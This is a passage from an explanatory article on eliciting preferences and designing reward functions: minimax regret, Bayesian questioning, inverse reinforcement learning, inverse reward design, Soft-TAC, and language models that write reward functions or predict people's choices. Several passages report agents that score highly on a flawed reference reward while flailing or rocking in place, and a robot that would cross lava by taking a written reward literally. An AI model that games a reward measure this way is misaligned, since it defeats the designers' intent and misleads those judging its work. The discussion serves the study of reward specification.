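so the question is worth $40. Asking about the midpoint, $1,050, would split the possibilities evenly but would be worth only $37.50, because $1,000 is the value at which her choice changes.

### Wrong answers, wrong assumptions and computing time

Mistakes affect the two approaches very differently. In the procedure of Boutilier and colleagues, each answer permanently excludes some values, and the program never asks a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. If the traveller answers wrongly, the program excludes her true utility function and cannot detect the error. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong, independently of each other, the chance that all of 80 answers are right is under 2 per cent. Many of the mistakes would concern values close to the midpoint and do little harm, but the guarantee about her greatest possible loss would no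 longer hold. The researchers leave robustness to such errors for future work, but they do allow for hesitation. If she says "I don't know", the program can record that the two options are close in value.

A Bayesian program can allow for mistakes by never treating an answer as certain. In the last example, the chance that the second flight is worth more than $1,000 starts at 60 per cent. If she answers such questions correctly nine times in ten, a yes raises the chance to 93 per cent. If she then says no to two differently worded versions of the question, it falls to 14 per cent, so later answers can correct a mistaken one. This works only if the errors are independent. When people consistently demand odds that are too good in standard gambles, asking about more such gambles makes the program more confident in the wrong value, unless it corrects for the bias.

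The Bayesian approach is also more sensitive to bad assumptions about what people want. A good starting distribution can make the first recommendation much better, as it did in Braziunas and Boutilier's earlier car-rental simulations. But suppose a program uses data from other customers to infer that the second flight is always worth at least $1,200. It will recommend that flight without asking, and a traveller who values it at $800 will lose $200. Minimax regret needs only bounds that contain the true values. Those bounds are also assumptions, and if an analyst makes them very wide to be safe, the program has to ask more questions to narrow them.

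Both methods require a lot of computation when there are many options. For the car-rental problem, a program can't compare every possible car with every other. Boutilier and colleagues start with a few rivals, find the best recommendation against those, add the rival that beats it by the most, and repeat until no new rival does better. One calculation needed 63 rivals and took 15 seconds. Choosing each question took 83 seconds on average, but limiting the computation to five seconds produced equally good questions. These times are from 2006, so current computers would be faster.

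To evaluate a question, a Bayesian program has to find the best option again for each possible answer, averaging over many possible utility functions. It usually has to approximate these averages by sampling. Neither kind of program can plan far ahead in a large problem, so in practice each chooses one question at a time. This can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together.

A program can also combine the approaches by using probabilities to choose the questions and minimax regret to choose the option, as Boutilier and colleagues suggest. With a poor starting distribution, the program would waste questions, but the limit on the customer's loss would still hold as long as her answers were correct.

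### When to stop asking

An analyst could keep asking questions until the greatest possible loss is zero, but the last questions tend to reduce it the least. In the car-rental simulations, the first 80 questions removed about 16 percentage points of possible loss, and the next 80 removed less than two. It usually makes more sense to stop when answering the next question would take more time and effort than a better decision could be worth to the person.

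For this, the analyst has to compare utility with effort. That is easy for the two flights, which have values in dollars. If answering a question takes $5 worth of the traveller's time, the $40 question is worth asking and the three-cent one isn't. For tickets A and B, he can tell her that choosing A would, at worst, be as bad for her as a drop of 0.6 percentage points in her chance of getting the best flight rather than the worst. She can then decide whether to continue.

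The choice of measure can matter as much as the threshold. A program that limits the greatest possible loss to $10 would keep asking about Braziunas and Boutilier's two flights, while one that limits the expected loss to $10 would stop before the first question. Limiting the greatest possible loss suits a decision the person makes once and can't reverse. The expected loss is a better guide for a program that books hundreds of cheap flights, since occasional small losses matter less than the time spent on questions.

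Both measures cover only the uncertainty that the model includes. If the traveller values comfort more on long flights, a program that uses an additive function and asks only about eight-hour flights could reach a maximum regret of zero and still book the wrong sixteen-hour flight. More questions about eight-hour flights would not reveal the error. Before stopping, the analyst should ask her to choose between a few complete flights of different lengths and check that the function predicts her choices.

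## Can the parameters be learned, or written by a language model?

A computer can set the parameters if it has enough examples of what a person prefers, and a language model can write a whole reward function from a sentence describing the task. With either method, people don't have to choose the numbers, but they still have to decide which attributes matter, which cases to learn from, and how to judge the result.

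### Fitting parameters to choices

Suppose the traveller's colleague has a record of 200 choices she made between pairs of flights. Some of them probably conflict, so he can't expect any weights to reproduce them all. Instead he can use a model that gives the probability of each choice. The usual one, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, is

P(x chosen over y) = exp(u(x)) / [exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(x) − u(y)])).

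If scores run from 0 to 1, this gives her only a 73 per cent chance of choosing the best flight over the worst, which is far too low. If we multiply the weights in her table by 10, ticket A scores 6.65 and ticket B scores 6.45, so she picks A over B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55 per cent. Ticket C scores 5.1, and she picks A over C 82 per cent of the time. In this model, the total of the weights therefore measures how consistent her choices are, and dividing each weight by the total gives the usual weights.

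To fit the model, a program adjusts the weights to make the full set of choices she actually made as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −log(P) over all her choices, where P is the probability the model gives to the option she picked. Picking A over C adds 0.19 to the loss, while picking C adds 1.74 and so changes the weights more.

The distances between the fitted utilities come from how often she wavers, and these distances may not match what she would say about gambles. If the colleague wants the function to handle risk, his record should include flights with uncertain delays.

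Learning more parameters requires comparisons that differ in more ways, for the same reason that test cases must vary every attribute against every other. If one flight in every recorded pair scores 0.3 higher on both duration and connections, even a thousand choices would reveal only the sum of the two weights.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a given precision, the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. That is manageable for an additive function. But if we assume only that more of each attribute is never worse, the information needed even to find the option with the highest total utility for two people grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the worst case.

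Ruling out implausible functions in advance can reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Efficient Utility Function Learning for Multi-Objective Parameter Optimization with Prior Knowledge* (Khan, Dietrich and Wirth, 2022) gives each attribute a curve with a few adjustable numbers and lets an expert fix some of them, for example by saying that lower values are better. Because a single best fit to a small sample tends to be overconfident, the program keeps many sets of parameters that explain the expert's preferences and averages over them. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) reports a similar reduction from assuming that the person always wants more and dislikes risk. If that assumption is false, extra comparisons won't correct it.

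Another way to learn the parameters is to combine many people's choices. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) fits a model with 200 parameters to users' choices between chatbot answers. No single user could supply enough comparisons to estimate that many parameters, but the average user's weights can be a poor guide to individuals. The estimates imply that 16 per cent of users put no weight on how accurate an answer was judged to be, while the user at the 75th percentile puts 1.6 times the average weight on it.

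### Learning from behaviour

People can often do a task well without being able to say how they trade off its attributes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that engineers often "manually tweaked" a reward function until the agent behaved as they wanted. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but didn't believe they could write down a reward function for driving well, so they proposed learning from demonstrations instead. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function.

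Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It has four steps:

1. Measure the expert's average total for each feature, such as time spent in the middle lane.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every agent trained so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a new agent with those weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is very small.

The method works because two drivers with nearly the same feature totals must have nearly the same reward. Suppose the expert averages 0.70 for speed and 0.60 for comfort, and a mixture of the trained agents averages 0.68 and 0.61. For any positive weights that sum to 1, the mixture scores at most 0.02 below the expert.

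This guarantee holds even if the program doesn't find the right weights. Abbeel and Ng say that it may not find them, since several sets of weights can explain the same behaviour. The agents drive about as well as the expert in the conditions of the demonstrations, but an engineer who reuses the weights on a different kind of road has no guarantee that they will work there. The method also needs someone who can demonstrate the task, so it can't be used for many of the decisions that people use utility functions for.

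### Treating a written function as evidence

In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function an engineer writes as evidence about the one she intended, given the environment she wrote it for.

In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that have only dirt and grass, and then it encounters lava. Suppose her function happens to give lava a weight of 0. The short route crosses two squares of lava, and the detour around it scores 6 points lower. A robot that took her function literally would cross the lava.

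But her test maps had no lava, so a function with any other lava weight would have worked just as well on them. The method expresses this as a probability:

P(written weights given true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that the written weights produce on the test maps).

β measures how good the engineer is at writing reward functions. At 0 she writes them at random, and at high values she nearly always writes one that works on her maps. Given the function she wrote, Bayes' rule then assigns a probability to every possible set of true weights. Her function gives strong evidence about the weights for dirt and grass but none about the weight for lava.

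Suppose the robot initially treats every lava weight from −10 to 10 as equally likely. The average is still 0, so a robot that maximised the average reward would still cross. The robot also has to be cautious and compare the worst cases. Crossing could lose it 20 points and going round loses 6, so it goes round. In a simulated grid world, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that combining uncertainty with caution did substantially better than taking the written function literally. It worked even when the engineer had given the robot no feature for lava and it had only unfamiliar raw sensor readings.

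The same caution would make the robot avoid a harmless wooden bridge, because that wasn't on the test maps either. The calculation also takes a lot of computing. For each possible set of true weights, the program has to work out how well other functions the engineer might have written would have performed, and doing this for each function requires solving a planning problem. The researchers approximate the calculation by sampling, or by treating the behaviour her function produces as if she had demonstrated it, which turns the problem back into inverse reinforcement learning.

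### Designing for one environment at a time

The same idea can make the original function easier to write. Engineers usually look for one set of weights that works in every test environment, but a change that improves behavior in one environment often makes it worse in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate function for each environment. A program then inferred a common set of weights by multiplying the probabilities from all the functions.

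In one experiment, 30 people recruited online set the weights for a robot crossing five small grids. In another, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Across the two experiments, setting weights separately for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time on average than setting one set of weights for all of them. It also reduced the gap between the reward earned in new environments and the best possible reward by 69.8 per cent.

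In follow-up experiments with five kinds of terrain, the method had a clear advantage when each grid contained three or four of them. The advantage was less clear with two kinds per grid, because the trade-offs were easy with or without the method, and with all five kinds, because each grid was then as hard as the whole problem. The method clearly saved time with five grids, but the saving was not statistically significant with three, seven or nine.

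The researchers showed these participants the ideal path in each environment, an advantage engineers rarely have, so the participants only had to find weights that reproduced it. The experiments therefore measured how well people can match known behaviour, and did not require them to decide what the robot should do.

### Maximising agreement directly

In the lunar-lander study, people who tuned eight weights by hand did better when they could see a score for their agreement with an expert. Muslimani and colleagues then had a program maximise that score. This is difficult because the score changes only when a pair of flights switches order, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

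Their method, Soft-TAC, replaces the jumps with a smooth curve. (TAC stands for Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the name of the agreement score.) The program maximises the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α × [G₁ − G₂]).

Here G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two runs, and y is 1 if the expert preferred the first run and −1 if she preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steeply it rises. As α grows, the result approaches the original score.

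Soft-TAC differs most from cross-entropy on pairs that the current weights get badly wrong. The table shows how strongly one such pair influences the weights when α is 1.

| How far the wrong run is ahead | Pull with cross-entropy | Pull with Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |

Ignoring the pair is sensible if the expert clicked on the wrong video or based her preference on something none of the features measures, but if she was right and the weights are bad, the program ignores the evidence it needs to correct them. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, random mistakes in the preferences don't change which weights are best, provided each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof applies in the limit where α becomes infinite, but training has to use a finite α because otherwise the jumps return.

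The researchers compared the two methods on four tasks.

| Task | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's default reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher (a robot arm), score | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot), score | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7 (a racing game), lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

Only the difference in lap time between the two methods was statistically significant. For the lander, Soft-TAC did about as well as the people who had seen the agreement score and significantly better than those who hadn't. But Soft-TAC learned from 148 of the expert's preferences, while each person saw only 15, so the comparison doesn't show that Soft-TAC makes better use of the same information.

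For the arm and the hopping robot, the researchers replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which has far more parameters and no list of features. They trained it on an average of 9,900 pairs per person for the arm and 5,700 for the hopping robot, which they made by comparing people's ratings of individual clips. Even so, the hopping robot scored only 40 per cent of what it achieved with the default reward function.

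In the racing game, the program had to learn only the weight on progress along the track. Soft-TAC raised it from the default of 1 to 7, while cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5, because a group of pairs that no weight could fit cancelled out the others. The researchers labelled 1,429 pairs by lap time instead of asking people for their preferences, so they already had an exact standard for a fast driver.

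They also tried to teach driving styles, using 118 pairs labelled by behaviour such as collisions. With the pairs that favoured aggressive driving, Soft-TAC gave overtaking a weight of 2.7 and gave almost no weight to collisions. The Soft-TAC agents left the track more often than those trained with cross-entropy, but they didn't finish significantly higher.

### Language models that write reward functions

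Language models can run the whole tuning loop, which researchers call iterative reward design (a different method from inverse reward design). A model can write several reward functions in each round and revise the best. In one run, a model wrote eight functions for a robot arm's button-pressing task. The best produced an agent that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

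*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods of this kind, given equal amounts of training. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the other five methods performed similarly to each other. The paper also tests 30 design choices, such as how many functions to write per round. Only four clearly helped, and all four were simple, like summarising the feedback before giving it to the model.

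The gains shrank in later rounds. The researchers think this is because most of the functions were weighted sums, and after the first round the models mainly adjusted the coefficients. At that point the models were doing much the same job as the traveller's colleague, but faster and with more attempts.

Their measure of success could also be misleading. Each task came with a reference reward, which was hidden from the model but which most of the methods used to pick the best function. For simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained agents received more than 75 per cent of the reference reward. The two researchers who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural, as the agents flailed their way forward. To check that the learning algorithm wasn't the cause, the researchers scripted two humanoids by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and these received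 similar scores. The panel was small and both raters worked on the project, but a reference reward that is high for rocking in place is clearly a bad measure of walking.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used no reference reward. They told GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, to make an agent that won races, followed the rules and showed good sportsmanship. A second model compared the trained agents, and one of the researchers commented on the best agent after each round. All ten runs produced an agent that drove cleanly enough to qualify, and three of these agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a champion agent whose reward function experts had designed by hand. When a language model gave the comments instead, only three of the ten agents qualified.

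In the same experiment, the model chose attributes more reliably than weights. All 200 functions that the researchers analysed rewarded progress and discouraged collisions and leaving the track, which are the main attributes of racing. When the researchers refitted the weights of the generated functions to match the best one, the refitted functions correlated almost perfectly with it on average. This suggests that even the functions that had produced poor agents contained nearly the right attributes.

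A near-perfect correlation still didn't guarantee good driving. The researchers retrained agents on two of the poor functions with the refitted weights. One improved, but the other finished higher in races while colliding more than the best function's agent. The correlation had been measured on laps recorded from other agents, and a new agent may learn to drive into the situations where two similar functions differ.

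The model that compared the agents agreed with people 74 per cent of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (79 per cent). When it had only video, without data on speed or position, its agreement fell to 63 per cent. The researchers had hoped to reject bad reward functions before training by checking whether each one agreed with the model's judgements. This check needed about 100 judgements to be comfortably better than guessing, but each round supplied only ten.

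### Language models that answer for people

If a language model could predict a person's preferences from a short conversation, it could replace most of the questions in an elicitation interview. Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether a model could make such predictions. They asked people in academic communities how the United States should allocate donor hearts. Each question compared two sets of results for the whole system, described by six attributes, such as years of life gained per heart and the share of disadvantaged patients who receive a transplant. An algorithm chose the questions so that each answer ruled out as many sets of weights on these attributes as possible.

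The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions each, ranging from 17 to 74. They then answered ten more random questions, and the weights predicted 76 per cent of these answers, or 80 per cent excluding those the person had marked as too close to call. The researchers left out people who gave up, on average after about eight questions, so the results describe the more patient participants.

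Thirteen people had also explained some of their answers in writing. The researchers gave three language models all of each person's earlier answers and explanations, and asked the models to predict that person's last ten answers.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Six fitted weights | 82.3% |
| Language models with answers and explanations | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language models that also saw the fitted weights | 72.3% to 79.2% |

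The best language model predicted just four fewer answers correctly than the weights did, out of only 130. The study doesn't show that a weighted sum is better than any language model, and the three models were not the strongest available in 2026. But the explanations gave the models no visible advantage, and every model did better when it was given the weights. The models also used the same 40 or so answers, so they didn't reduce the number of questions.

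A language model can also ask the questions, which is the subject of *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025). In principle, this could reveal attributes nobody had thought to list. If the traveller mentions that she can't sleep on planes, a model could ask about departure times, while an algorithm with four fixed attributes never would. However, the way the model words its questions may influence the answers.

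### What people still have to provide

A missing attribute can distort the weights that a program learns for the others. Suppose the traveller dislikes night flights, and all the ten-hour flights in her record leave at night. With her original weights, cutting a flight from twelve hours to ten adds 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 to its utility for her. If leaving at night subtracts 0.06, the shorter flight is only 0.03 better, so a program that learns from her choices gives duration a weight of about 0.10 instead of 0.30. When the airline moves the ten-hour flight to the morning, the program will undervalue it.

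Someone also has to choose the cases, or at least assemble the collection that a program like He and Dragan's searches. Ratner and colleagues left open how to pick a suitable number of environments from the very large sets that real robots face.

The easiest way to check a fitted function is to hold back some of the person's choices. With fifteen choices, the traveller's colleague could fit the weights to ten and see how many of the other five they predict. Predicting all five would be better evidence than reproducing the first ten, though flipping a coin for each choice would also get all five right once in 32 attempts on average.

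Such a test shows whether the function predicts her answers, but she may answer both sets of questions with the same bias. It also helps to look at what the function recommends. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged their participants' weights and used them to design a new policy for allocating hearts. In a simulation with patient records from 2019, the new policy achieved 95 per cent of the best possible utility, compared with 66 per cent for the current policy. This result doesn't test the weights, because the same weights determine the score. A policy that gave each heart to the patient with the most years to gain reached 92 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the exact weights.

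The results are easier to judge. In the simulation, the new policy gained 10.1 years of life per heart instead of 4.5 and gave more transplants to both groups of disadvantaged patients, but hearts travelled 731 miles on average instead of 610. Surgeons and patients could compare the two policies' results without knowing any of the weights.
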